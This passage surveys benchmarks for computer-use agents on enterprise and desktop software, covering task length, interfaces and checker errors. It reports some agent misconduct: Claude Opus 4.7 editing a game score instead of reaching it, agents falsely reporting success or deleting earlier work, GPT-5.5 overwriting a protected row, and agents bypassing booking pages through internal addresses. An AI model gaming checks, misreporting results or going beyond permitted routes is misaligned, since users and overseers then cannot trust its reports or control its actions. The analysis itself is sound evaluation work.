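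ServiceNow and Salesforce have each tried both approaches. WorkArena and SCUBA use the companies' live products, while EnterpriseOps-Gym and CRM-Agent-Bench use simulated systems. Malay and colleagues wanted a realistic environment that others could reproduce without exposing proprietary systems, and Banerjee and colleagues wanted one that runs without a vendor's servers. They also wanted to measure how well agents carry out a workflow separately from how well they read a screen. Rebuilding a system loses less in this kind of test because the agent never sees the pages. But the builders have to anticipate every way the real system could refuse a request, and they will probably miss some.

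Two compromises avoid part of the problem. *ProSoftArena* runs fixed versions of real commercial programs in a Windows virtual machine, an approach that isn't possible with cloud services. *EntWorld* and *TheAgentCompany* use real software that testers can run themselves, but much of it isn't what large companies use.

A company that wants an agent to configure Salesforce would learn more from SCUBA than from a test that uses a copy of the software. A copy is better for comparing two models released a year apart, because it stays the same.

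### Software that few tests cover

According to *Gym-Anything* (2026), existing tests mostly cover consumer programs, which represent a small slice of the economy. It uses agents to turn software into test environments automatically, which has produced over 10,000 tasks in more than 200 programs, including some for each of the 22 major occupation groups in US statistics. *Gym-Anything* reports a pass rate of 14% on the long tasks, even with an extra step that catches agents that stop too early. Its coverage is much broader than that of earlier tests, but tasks produced this way are likely to be less realistic than those based on watching hospital staff.

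Accounting still has few tests of its own. *StarHarness* (2026) uses 100 finance workflows from AutomationBench, which simulates 47 online business applications. Bechard and colleagues wrote 207 tasks for the open-source ERP system ERPNext. None of the tests in this section runs in a live commercial accounting system, such as SAP's or Oracle's, even though mistakes there can be expensive.

Snorkel AI, a data company, wrote a test of 25 tasks in KiCad, a free program for designing circuits, and the best agent completed four. Each of the four involved editing a single component, and the agent failed all 16 tasks that required building a circuit from scratch. The scores don't show whether the agent lacked knowledge of electronics or couldn't place and connect the parts on the screen.

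Old business software is another gap, which matters because such software often has no programming interface, so agents can only use it through the screen. *LegacyWorld* (2026) tests agents on workflows in this software but gives them step-by-step instructions, some written by experts and others generated by a language model from a screen recording. Because the instructions supply the procedure, the benchmark mostly tests interface skill.

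The software that companies build for themselves is probably the least tested, because outsiders can't access it. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the 852 tasks in *EnterpriseClawBench* from real workplace sessions with agents but couldn't release them, because the sessions contain a company's internal information.

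## Task length: from a few clicks to hours of work

Agents in professional programs completed fewer whole jobs than single operations, likely in part because whole jobs are longer. A task can be long because it needs many actions, takes a skilled person a lot of time, or has later steps that depend on information from much earlier ones. These often occur together, but a task can be long in only one of these ways.

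One task in the original OSWorld takes 104 steps, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The agent marks students' multiple-choice papers and enters the scores in a spreadsheet. This takes a lot of clicking, but the agent has little to remember except the answer key.

The vaccination-booking task in OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld, is closer to the reverse. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) explains that the agent must apply a rule from one document to dates in another. The third dose of the hepatitis B vaccine must come at least 16 weeks after the first and 8 weeks after the second. The patient got the second dose 70 days after the first and the third 40 days later. That put the third dose 110 days after the first instead of the required 112, so the patient needs a fourth. Claude Opus 4.7 counted three doses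 and marked hepatitis B as complete.

The number of actions also depends on the agent. Another OSWorld 2.0 task is to reach a target score in the dinosaur game built into the Chrome browser. Simular's own agent, Sai, took 23 turns because it wrote a program that watched the screen and jumped. GPT-5.6 Sol took 46 turns with a similar approach. Claude Opus 4.7 took 201 turns, and eventually gave up playing and edited the score.

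### How errors compound

The calculation for GPT-4o on Spider2-V treated actions as independent and assumed that one error ruins the task. On those assumptions, an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a five-step task with probability

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

To complete 90% of such tasks, it needs a success rate of $0.9^{1/5} \approx 0.98$ on each step. The requirement gets much stricter as the number of steps grows:

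| Steps | Tasks completed if each step succeeds 99% of the time | Success rate per step needed to complete 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 97.9% |
| 30 | 74% | 99.65% |
| 300 | 5% | 99.965% |

Real agents can depart from this formula in two ways. First, they can notice and repair mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 20% of steps but fixes half of these errors, its effective success rate per step is 90%, and it completes 59% of five-step tasks instead of 33%.

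Errors also aren't independent. An early mistake often causes later ones, and some tasks are hard for an agent from start to finish. Both effects concentrate errors in the same runs, which leaves more runs with no errors. For a given average error rate per step, an agent will therefore usually complete more tasks than the formula predicts.

### Repetitive work: OS-Marathon

This is especially clear in repetitive work because each part of the task is nearly the same. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report, grading a batch of exams and filling in an insurance claim. Most take a person between 50 and 200 steps. Agents are scored on single fields, on subtasks (such as one receipt entered correctly in full) and on whole tasks, which include closing steps like sending the finished form.

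| | Fields | Subtasks | Whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with its native computer use | 68.3% | 51.4% | 11.5% |
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | 33.5% | 23.4% | 2.8% |
| People | 88.4% | 80.5% | 82.6% |

If a task had five independent subtasks, a 51.4% success rate on each would mean completing the whole task only 3.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 completed 11.5% of whole tasks, so its errors seem to cluster in the same tasks. People's errors must be even more concentrated. Their score on whole tasks is higher than their score on subtasks, which is impossible if both averages weight the same runs equally, so Wu and colleagues probably averaged the groups of tasks differently.

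GPT-5.4 seems to complete a smaller share of longer tasks because its errors compound. It got 70.1% of fields right in tasks that people finish within 100 steps and 66.5% in longer ones, but it completed 16.2% of the shorter tasks and only 6.8% of the longer ones.

Agents also often stopped too early. In one insurance claim, GPT-5.4 entered only two of the five supporting files, then started the closing email, put the subject line in the "To" field and never sent it. In expense reports, an agent could apparently mistake the message "Invoice submitted successfully" for confirmation that the whole job was done.

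When Wu and colleagues split the job so that a fresh Agent S2.5 handled each receipt, the share of correct subtasks fell from 25.3% to 16.0%. In one run, the fifth agent deleted receipts that earlier agents had uploaded, looked for them in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth agent found a form with every number filled in, assumed that only the upload was missing, uploaded its receipt and reported success. Each agent had less to remember, but they all worked on the same form, so later agents inherited earlier agents' mistakes.

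A recording of a person doing a few of the subtasks did help. The agent could look up the part relevant to its current step, which raised the share of correct subtasks to 41.2%. As with the hints on WorkArena, much of the difficulty was evidently in knowing the procedure.

### From OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0

Most of the original OSWorld tasks are short. According to Epoch AI, only about 12% need more than 20 steps. Simular (2025) announced in December that its Agent S had scored 72.6% on the benchmark, less than one task ahead of the students whom Xie and colleagues had tested.

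XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, had meanwhile fixed more than 300 problems with it, such as ambiguous instructions and websites that had changed. On the corrected version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% in 2026, and Yutori lists a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%.

Existing tasks left so little to measure that researchers needed longer ones. *ChainWorld* (2026) makes them by linking existing OSWorld tasks and reusing their checkers. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) instead uses 108 new workflows designed so that their parts depend on one another. They span professional and everyday work and use desktop programs and 31 self-hosted websites. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and about 70% take more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 made 318 tool calls (individual actions such as clicks) per task, compared with about 30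 in the original OSWorld.

In one workflow, the agent submits an expense claim through an old company portal. It has to read the guidelines in a PDF to find the right account codes, then match email receipts with bank charges. Some receipts show several amounts, only one of which is correct. The employee's ID number appears in an earlier claim but not in the instructions. While the agent is working, an email can arrive that changes one of the figures. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by a language model with a fixed set of facts.

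Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result at release, completing 20.6% of the workflows. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. The test has only 108 tasks, so the standard error is nearly 4 points and the order of the two Claude models could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the older test, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Compounding errors alone don't explain this gap. A score of 83.5% on tasks of about 30 steps implies a success rate of 99.4% per step. At that rate, Opus 4.8 should complete 32% of OSWorld 2.0 when it sends one action at a time, using about 190 actions per task, but it completed 18.5%. When it could send several actions at once, it used about 480 per task, so the formula predicts 6%, but it completed 20.6%. The score rose where the formula predicted a fall, because an agent that takes more actions isn't necessarily facing a longer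 task.

### What made agents fail

Human working time better predicts whether a model will complete a workflow. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any that take longer.

Task length only partly explains difficulty for agents. Of the workflows that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were still hard for agents, with an average partial score below 30%. That figure could come from as few as nine tasks, but there are plausible reasons why a short task might be hard for an agent. In one hotel booking task, a pop-up moves around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent takes a screenshot, decides where to click and clicks where the pop-up used to be.

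Yuan and colleagues read the agents' runs and found few problems with basic clicking or coding. More often, the agents lost track of the task. In one workflow, agents had to record approved purchases in a spreadsheet while chat messages changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one manager's approval of a purchase.

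In a talk published in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Yuan described agents that read a number in the first few steps and had forgotten it by step 300. Many kept such details only in their own compressed reasoning. This also explains why an agent sometimes gets the hardest part of a workflow right and a simple number wrong. Agents often guessed when evidence was missing instead of asking the user. In a visa application, the weaker agents submitted the form without the required financial evidence.

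Finally, agents rarely went back to fix their mistakes. Each model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair. Since these agents failed most of the workflows, the low share more likely means that they didn't notice their errors or didn't act on them than that they had little to repair. In terms of the formula, they got little of the benefit that repair can bring.

### Complete success and partial credit

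OSWorld 2.0 reports two scores. Complete success, or the "binary" score, is the share of workflows in which the agent passes every check. The partial score gives credit for each check passed, with more weight on the more important ones. Workflows have about 27 checks on average. Claude Opus 4.8 passed every check on 20.6% of workflows and had a partial score of 54.8%, so it must have averaged about 43% on the rest.

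Partial scores and complete success rates are easy to confuse, partly because some companies' announcements don't label them clearly. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0 without naming the measure. The same table lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 54.8%, which is its partial score, so the 62.6% must be a partial score too. Simular's announcement first calls Sai's 73% a "success rate", but a chart further down labels it a partial score and gives complete success as 28.25%.

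The June result of 20.6% should therefore be compared with 28.25% for Sai, not with the partial scores of 62.6% and 73%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparable figure is 23.1% according to Simular, or 27.3% on the leaderboard in *OSWorld 2.0* by Snorkel AI, which supported the benchmark's development. These are improvements of 3 to 8 points on the June result, while the partial scores seem to show improvements of 8 to 18.

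| System | Version | Complete | Partial | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Sai | 2.0 | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Sai | 2.1 | 41.7% | 77.3% | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | apparently 2.1 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |

The jump at the bottom of the table probably comes more from a change in the test than from better agents. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at the same settings, with complete success rates of 31.4% and 44.3%. The higher row's partial score matches the one Simular quotes for version 2.1 of the test, so the new version alone appears to have raised complete success by about 13 points. Sai's score rose by about as much between versions.

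Steel.dev, which compiles published scores, lists a partial score of 77.9% and a complete success rate of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading. It lists only partial scores for GPT-6 Astra (72.6%) and Gemini 4 Argon (69.2%), on a subset of the tasks that can run offline. The best agents still fail more than half of these workflows, though the share they complete has roughly doubled since June, partly because of the new version.

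Partial credit helps compare agents when almost all of them fail, because it separates an agent that does most of the work from one that does nothing. But it doesn't measure how much work an agent saves. The checks are independent of one another and cover only the final state, so an agent can earn credit for late steps that rest on an early mistake. If an expense claim has the right codes and receipts but the wrong total, finding the error may take a person nearly as long as redoing the claim.

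### Step limits and token budgets

On long tasks, the step limit can determine the ranking. Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives results for limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps, shown here as complete success and partial score.

| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% / 46.7% | 13.0% / 49.5% | 13.0% / 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 4.6% / 20.3% | 13.0% / 39.8% | 13.9% / 49.1% |
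| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 4.6% / 20.0% | 6.5% / 35.8% | 8.3% / 41.5% |

GPT-5.5 scores almost three times as high as Claude Opus 4.7 when agents are limited to 150 steps, but the two are level at 500. GPT-5.5 sends several actions per step and needed only 95 steps per task, so the limit hardly affected it. Opus 4.7 sent one action per step and averaged 318 steps when allowed 500, so the lower limit must have ended many of its runs early. The same step limit therefore allows very different amounts of work, depending on how many actions the harness lets an agent send at once.

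Raising the step limit eventually adds few or no completed workflows. GPT-5.5 gained nothing beyond 300 steps, and Opus 4.7 completed only one more workflow with 500 steps than with 300, although its partial score rose by 9 points.

Raising Claude Sonnet 4.6 from medium to maximum thinking effort increased its cost per task from $14.4 to $22.3 and its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%, but it completed nine workflows instead of ten. Yuan and colleagues estimate that, for the best models, each additional percentage point of complete success requires 25,000 to 30,000 more output tokens per task. This estimate is rough because it comes from comparing different models whose scores are only a few points apart.

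Cost per completed workflow is a fairer measure. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and succeeded on about one in five, so each success cost roughly $350. GPT-5.5 cost about $196 per success and Sai, by Simular's figures, about $56. These figures exclude the time a person spends checking which attempts succeeded.

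## Screen, ready-made tools or terminal: which interface the agent uses

Agents completed some OSWorld 2.0 workflows while barely using the software they were supposed to operate. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) describes a task to book a hotel suite in which GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the internal address that receives reservations and sent the booking there directly instead of filling in the form. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus both bought a train ticket the same way, and GPT-5.5 combined two pictures with a Python script instead of using the image editor GIMP.

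Whether these runs should count depends on the purpose of the test. The guest gets the room either way, but a company whose records system accepts only clicks and typing would learn nothing about using an agent on that system from a run that bypassed the booking page.

Many enterprise platforms also have an official application programming interface (API), a set of addresses through which other programs can read and change the platform's records. On ServiceNow, one short command can request the ten newest open incidents, and the reply is plain data instead of a page. An agent that can work this way may not need the screen.

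### Three agents on the same tasks

Bechard and colleagues, who work at ServiceNow, tested this on 729 tasks. They adapted 330 ServiceNow instances from WorkArena and 192 GitLab instances from WebArena, and wrote 207 new ones for ERPNext. They ran four models, each as three kinds of agent:

- The tool-use agent chose from ready-made functions, which it received through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for software to offer functions to language models. The researchers used popular open-source MCP servers without changing them.
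- The web agent worked in a browser, mainly from the accessibility tree and screenshots.
- The terminal agent, called StarShell, wrote commands that called the platform's API and could save files.

The ServiceNow tasks differ from the originals in two ways. Agents no longer start on the right page, so they have to find it. To pass a filtering task, an agent now returns a web address that displays the right list. A terminal agent can write that address without opening the filter panel on which GPT-4o failed every time in 2024, so the task no longer requires the same skill as the original.

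The table gives success rates on the 330 ServiceNow tasks, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Model | Tool-use agent | Web agent | Terminal agent | Web cost ÷ terminal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5% ($0.76) | 72.4% ($4.49) | 73.6% ($0.78) | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.1% ($0.66) | 77.6% ($4.21) | 79.1% ($1.94) | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.5% ($0.14) | 69.4% ($0.54) | 77.0% ($0.20) | 2.7 |
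| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% ($0.10) | 62.1% ($0.68) | 78.5% ($0.10) | 6.8 |

The terminal agent scored higher than the web agent with every model, but the margins for the two Claude models, 1.2 and 1.5 points, are smaller than one standard error. Gemini's 16.4-point gap is far too large to be chance, since the standard deviation of its results over three runs was at most 1.4 points. GPT-5.4's 7.6-point gap is probably real too.

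Which agent does better also depends on the platform. On GitLab, the web agent led with all four models, by 1.7 to 10.1 points. Over all 729 tasks, the two agents scored within about a point of each other with three of the models, and only Gemini did clearly better in the terminal (77.5% against 68.9%).

The terminal's more consistent advantage is its lower cost. A web agent has to process a long page outline, and sometimes a screenshot, at nearly every step. One pass through the main experiment cost about $8,650, including $6,115 for the web agents.

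With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, each completed task cost about $6.60 with ready-made functions, $6.20 in the browser and $1.06 in the terminal. These figures are cost divided by success rate. Tool-use agents look cheap in the table because they often gave up early.

Smaller models had more trouble with the browser. Qwen-3.6-27B, an open model, completed 54.5% of all tasks in the terminal, 34.8% in the browser and 31.9% with ready-made functions.

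### Ordering an iPad

One of the ServiceNow tasks is to order an iPad Pro from the company catalogue, and Bechard and colleagues show how each kind of agent tried to do it.

The tool-use agent found the iPad in the catalogue but had no function for placing an order. It created a support ticket instead and failed the task. The web agent reached the catalogue page, mishandled its nested frames and failed after a long and expensive run.

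The terminal agent also made mistakes, first sending requests with misplaced quotation marks and others to addresses that didn't exist. It fixed the quotation problem by writing the order details to a temporary file, then tried other addresses until one worked. It completed the order at about a tenth of the web agent's cost.

The web agent's failure here is unusual. Averaged over the four models, web agents completed 90.6% of catalogue orders and terminal agents 96.1%. Tool-use agents completed none, so the failure of the tool-use agent here is typical.

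### Why 83 functions did worse than seven

The ServiceNow server offered 83 functions, including 15 for managing software projects, which none of the tasks needed. It had none for ordering from the catalogue, reading a dashboard or working with hardware records. Of the 330 tasks, 210 were impossible for the tool-use agent.

Missing functions only partly explain the tool-use agents' lower scores. On the 120 tasks that all three agents could attempt, tool-use agents completed 24.2% to 39.2%, while terminal agents completed 75.8% to 86.7%. Each function accepts a fixed set of parameters. If a function for creating incidents has no parameter for a field that the task mentions, the agent can't fill in that field, even though the API would accept it.

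The ERPNext server had seven functions, but they were general. For example, one could create a record of any type with any fields. Tool-use agents completed 55.6% to 68.9% of the ERPNext tasks, within about 7 to 12 points of the terminal agents.

To find out how much the terminal itself contributed, Bechard and colleagues built a fourth agent that had a single function for sending any request to the API, but no command line or files.

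| Model | Ready-made functions | One general function | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 73.5% ($0.15) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.2% ($0.25) | 78.7% ($1.22) |

Over all 729 tasks, the one-function agent did as well as the terminal agent for about a quarter of the cost, so free use of the API is what helps on these tasks, and a terminal is only one way to provide it. A terminal should matter more in larger jobs. It lets an agent save a long list to a file or update hundreds of records with one short script, whereas the one-function agent needs a separate request for each record.

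The earlier results may partly reflect the uneven quality of the ready-made servers, and a company could build better ones. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft with 60 functions written specifically for TheAgentCompany's simulated software firm. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 24.1% of the tasks with those functions and 50.6% with only a command line. Giving it both brought no further gain. On APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, the command line's lead was smaller (30.0% against 24.2%), probably because the analysis there is harder than reaching the data.

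Mak and colleagues still see a use for fixed functions where a company's security rules bar an agent from running arbitrary code. In that case they suggest letting the model write short programs that can call only the approved functions, because this used fewer tokens than calling them one at a time.

### Knowing the API

Terminal agents need to know a platform's peculiarities just as web agents do. In ERPNext, a field called "so_required" must be set to 1 to let users create invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what its name suggests. One agent created everything else correctly but left the field at 0 and failed.

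Bechard and colleagues let the terminal agent keep notes as it went through the tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, the notes raised success from 73.6% to 77.0% and cut the cost per task from $0.78 to $0.44. Giving the agent the official documentation lowered success to 67.3%. In one case, an agent with the documentation followed its procedure for ordering a laptop, adding it to a cart and checking out, and the order went through without the software options the task asked for. An agent without the documentation found a single command that placed the complete order.

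As on WorkArena and Spider2-V, records of practice helped more than manuals did. But ERPNext's documentation, which has a page for each type of record, raised Sonnet's success rate there by nearly 5 points.

### Work that needs the screen

The API didn't help with ServiceNow tasks that required logging in as another user. Terminal agents failed all of these tasks, while web agents, which needed only two clicks, completed 95%. A terminal agent would find what looked like the right address and receive a reply indicating success, but nothing changed. ServiceNow tracks who is logged in through browser cookies, and no agent worked out how to copy them. Logging in as another user is of little use anyway to an agent that doesn't look at pages.

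A web agent can read a chart's value off the page. A terminal agent has to find the underlying records and repeat the calculation, and its answer may differ from the chart because of rounding. Web agents still did no better on these tasks, completing 36.2% against 39.1% for terminal agents. Much of the difficulty may be in finding the dashboard, since Gemini 3 Pro did far better on chart questions in Lù and Reddy's tests, where agents started on the right page.

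On GitLab, the web agents did benefit from the pages, which show how many changes each contributor has made. A terminal agent has to count them from the project's history.

The clearest gap is in tools for drawing workflows. In ServiceNow's Flow Designer, users automate a procedure by arranging its steps on the screen. For example, a workflow can find the urgent incidents assigned to a certain person every day and email that person a list. ServiceNow's public API has no reliable way to create these workflows. Bechard and colleagues consider such cases uncommon in practice, and none of their 729 tasks includes one. Administrators who configure a platform, like the Salesforce users whom Dai and colleagues interviewed, may encounter them more often than the employees whose work WorkArena is based on.

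### Combining the terminal and the browser

A combined agent could use the terminal for most work and the browser for the exceptions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the web agent failed, and the web agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. A system that always picked the right agent in advance would solve 89.1% of the tasks.

That ceiling is probably too high to aim for. Some of the 106 tasks must be ones that either agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and on those the calculation gives Sonnet two tries. Running the terminal agent twice and counting the better result would also raise its score.

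The actual combined agent scored 72.1% with Sonnet, slightly below both separate agents. It was instructed to prefer the terminal for working with data, but 82% of its actions were in the browser. On filtering tasks, it spent 30 to 50 actions on the filter panel and often ran out of turns.

Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the same combination, reaching 83.0%, the best ServiceNow result in the study, at $2.57 per task. That is only 3.9 points above Opus with the terminal alone, a little more than one standard error, and it costs a third more. The 83.0% can't be compared with the 89.1%, which the researchers calculated from Sonnet's runs.

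### Screen and command line in desktop programs

ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext all have good APIs. Many desktop programs don't, and comparisons there have turned out differently.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared screen and command-line agents on 440 tasks in 18 programs, including the sound editor Audacity, the design program FreeCAD and the LibreOffice suite. Both kinds of agent had the same goals, starting states and checkers, which makes this a much better test of the two interfaces than Spider2-V's few command-line tasks.

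The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks, while the best command-line agent, which used the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%. Using the command line, GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3%.

"Command line" meant something narrower here than in the StarShell study. Agents had to use CLI-Anything, which packages programs as sets of commands, and weren't allowed to write code that edited the files directly. The commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. In one task, agents had to add four chapter labels to a recording in Audacity. The screen agents used the program's menus, but the available commands didn't reliably create labels, so all the command-line agents failed.

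Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands, using the checkers to find what was missing. The command-line agent's success rate rose to 69.3%, above that of the best screen agent. This is an upper limit, since nobody in ordinary use would know in advance what a checker will look for. But it shows that missing commands caused much of the gap.

Screen agents have their own weakness in long, repetitive construction. In one task, agents had to make a four-page diagram with labelled boxes and connecting lines in the diagram program draw.io. All the command-line agents succeeded, while all the screen agents failed. In the runs that Zhou and colleagues describe, the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the pages unfinished.

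*OpenComputer* (2026), the source of most of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, compares the two approaches on 343 tasks selected to suit both. All three studies include Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its results can be set side by side.

| Comparison | Software | Through the screen or browser | Through commands or functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bechard and colleagues | Three web platforms | 72.2% | 73.5% with one general function, 72.7% in a terminal, 32.9% with ready-made functions |
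| *OpenComputer* | 14 desktop programs | 73.0% | 67.2% in a terminal |
| Zhou and colleagues | 18 desktop programs | 49.1% | 25.2% with a fixed set of commands |

Agents using the screen do about as well as agents that can use the terminal freely, and far better than agents limited to a fixed list of commands. In *OpenComputer*, Sonnet was much faster in the terminal, taking 141 seconds per task against 622 on the screen.

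Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, compared the two interfaces as equally as possible. They built programs for four visual tasks, such as finding a place in a 3D building, and gave the same Gemini model either buttons to click or text commands for the same operations. Scores were within four points on every task, and the screen was ahead on two. These aren't office tasks, but the result agrees with the others. What an agent can access through an interface seems to matter more than whether it clicks or types commands.

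### What should a benchmark measure?

Bechard and colleagues argue that agents should use the API by default and open a browser only for the exceptions. They also want platform makers to let programs do everything that users can do on the screen. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends much the same approach, with the screen as a fallback. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026) proposes a measure of how many of an application's features agents can call, which a company could use to judge in advance whether this approach could work for its software.

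The best evidence for this position is the cost. The ServiceNow and GitLab tasks also came from benchmarks designed for web agents, so the choice of tasks didn't favour the terminal.

The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Most of the tasks need only a handful of API calls, and every task takes place in one system and one session. The researchers expect the results to hold for more complex work but haven't shown it. The checkers test only for the requested change, and a separate audit covers changes that nobody asked for.

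The comparison may also have been a little unfair to the web agents. The terminal agent's instructions included a working example of a filtered and sorted request, while the web agent's had no comparable example, and 120 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks are about filtering or sorting lists. A better browser harness might also narrow the gap in cost or accuracy, since the harness affected results on HealthAdminBench. Current models are also much better at using the screen, as their scores on Artificial Analysis' office tasks show.

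The opposing argument is that much professional software has no usable API. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) gives old finance and healthcare systems and industrial control software as examples. It also estimates that 60–80% of enterprise workflows are accessible only through graphical interfaces, but that figure comes from a 2018 publication, so it's best to ignore the exact number. The examples are convincing without it, and StarShell's results don't apply to such software because they depend on a good API.

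Steelman Labs adds that agents bypass the screen because they are bad at using it. It calls this wasteful because clicking a button should take less work than reverse-engineering a website. Steelman Labs has an interest in this argument because it is developing a screen-use model. It also gives no count to support its claim that agents bypassed the screen in most OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

This seems to contradict the finding that web agents cost two to seven times as much as terminal agents, but StarShell had an official API, login details and an example request, while GPT-5.5 had to discover how the hotel's website worked before it could book the room. The website's owner never intended outsiders to use that internal address, so a request sent there might also skip checks that the booking page makes. A good result with an official API is therefore weak evidence for accepting every route an agent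 might take.

Two years ago agents needed numbered marks to click accurately, and Aggarwal and Welleck attribute the improvement since then to training on that skill in large numbers of practice environments. If developers train agents on tasks that reward reaching the right final state by any method, the agents will presumably practise methods that avoid the screen. They would then be least prepared for old software that they can only operate through the screen.

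A company choosing an agent for ServiceNow or GitLab should care mostly about whether the agent gets the job done and what it costs, so it should look for a test that allows any official route. For a hospital with an old records system, only a screen-only score is much use. Ideally, a benchmark would report both scores on the same tasks, as Zhou and colleagues did.

A test can name one interface without limiting the agent to it. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP functions with the command line on one software task, and only 6 of 21 runs used the MCP functions attached to the agent exclusively. The web agent in the StarShell study could run JavaScript inside the page, so it wasn't strictly limited to clicking. A checker that looks only at the final state can't detect which interface the agent used, and Dong and colleagues warn that such checkers can reward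 invalid shortcuts. Testers who want a screen-only score have to block the other routes or read the run logs.

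## How success is checked and when the verdict is wrong

Any mistake by the checker changes a benchmark's score. A checker can reject a run in which the agent did the job, which is a false negative, or accept one in which it didn't, which is a false positive. Sometimes the task itself is broken, so no agent could pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls a test's outcomes valid only if the checker accepts every run that completes the task and rejects every run that doesn't.

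### Four kinds of checker

- A state comparison looks for the expected file, setting or database record, as most of WorkArena's checkers do.
- An execution check runs what the agent built, as in Spider2-V's Airflow task.
- Answer matching compares the agent's reply with a stored answer, as WebArena does for questions.
- A model judge is a language model that reads a record of the run and decides whether the agent succeeded. It often works from a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria.

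Suppose an agent has to write and run a script that joins two customer lists into one file, then report how many customers the file contains. The right number is 1204. Each kind of checker can pass a failed attempt or reject a successful one.

| Checker | Good work it could reject | Bad work it could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the file with a reference copy | The right rows in a different order | Phone numbers in the wrong column, if it compares only names |
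| Run the agent's script | A script that needs a library missing from the checker's machine | A script that runs without errors but drops some customers |
| Match the answer | "1,204", with a comma | "Either 1204 or 1240", if it only looks for 1204 in the reply |
| Model judge | A correct file that doesn't appear in the screenshots it receives | An agent that reports success but never saved the file |

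Similar mistakes occur in real benchmarks. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes an OSWorld task to join two data files. The instructions didn't cover the header rows, so the maintainers had to accept every sensible way of joining the files. Epoch AI found a car rental task that specified only the dates, while its checker also required noon as the pick-up and return time. In another task, a spreadsheet is zoomed to 260% and the user wants to zoom out "a little bit". The checker tests only whether the zoom level has fallen, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes.

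A checker can also rely on the wrong evidence. In MedAgentBench, a clinical benchmark, a tool reports that it has written to a record when it hasn't. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), the checker then takes that report as proof.

### An audit of 150 failed runs

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues examined how often a verdict of failure is wrong, using 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld. The other 93 came from *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a collection of runs by GPT-4o and other models of its time. The collection includes runs on VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena with tasks that depend on images, and AssistantBench, which asks questions that agents answer by searching the live web.

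GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet each labelled all 150 runs independently, using the agent's reasoning and actions and the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the runs, made up of the 74 where the models' labels differed on the verdict or the cause of failure and 30 where they matched. If the two groups agreed, their label was final, and otherwise a majority vote decided. For the remaining 46 runs, Dong and colleagues kept the models' shared label.

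| Benchmark | Failures audited | Good work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
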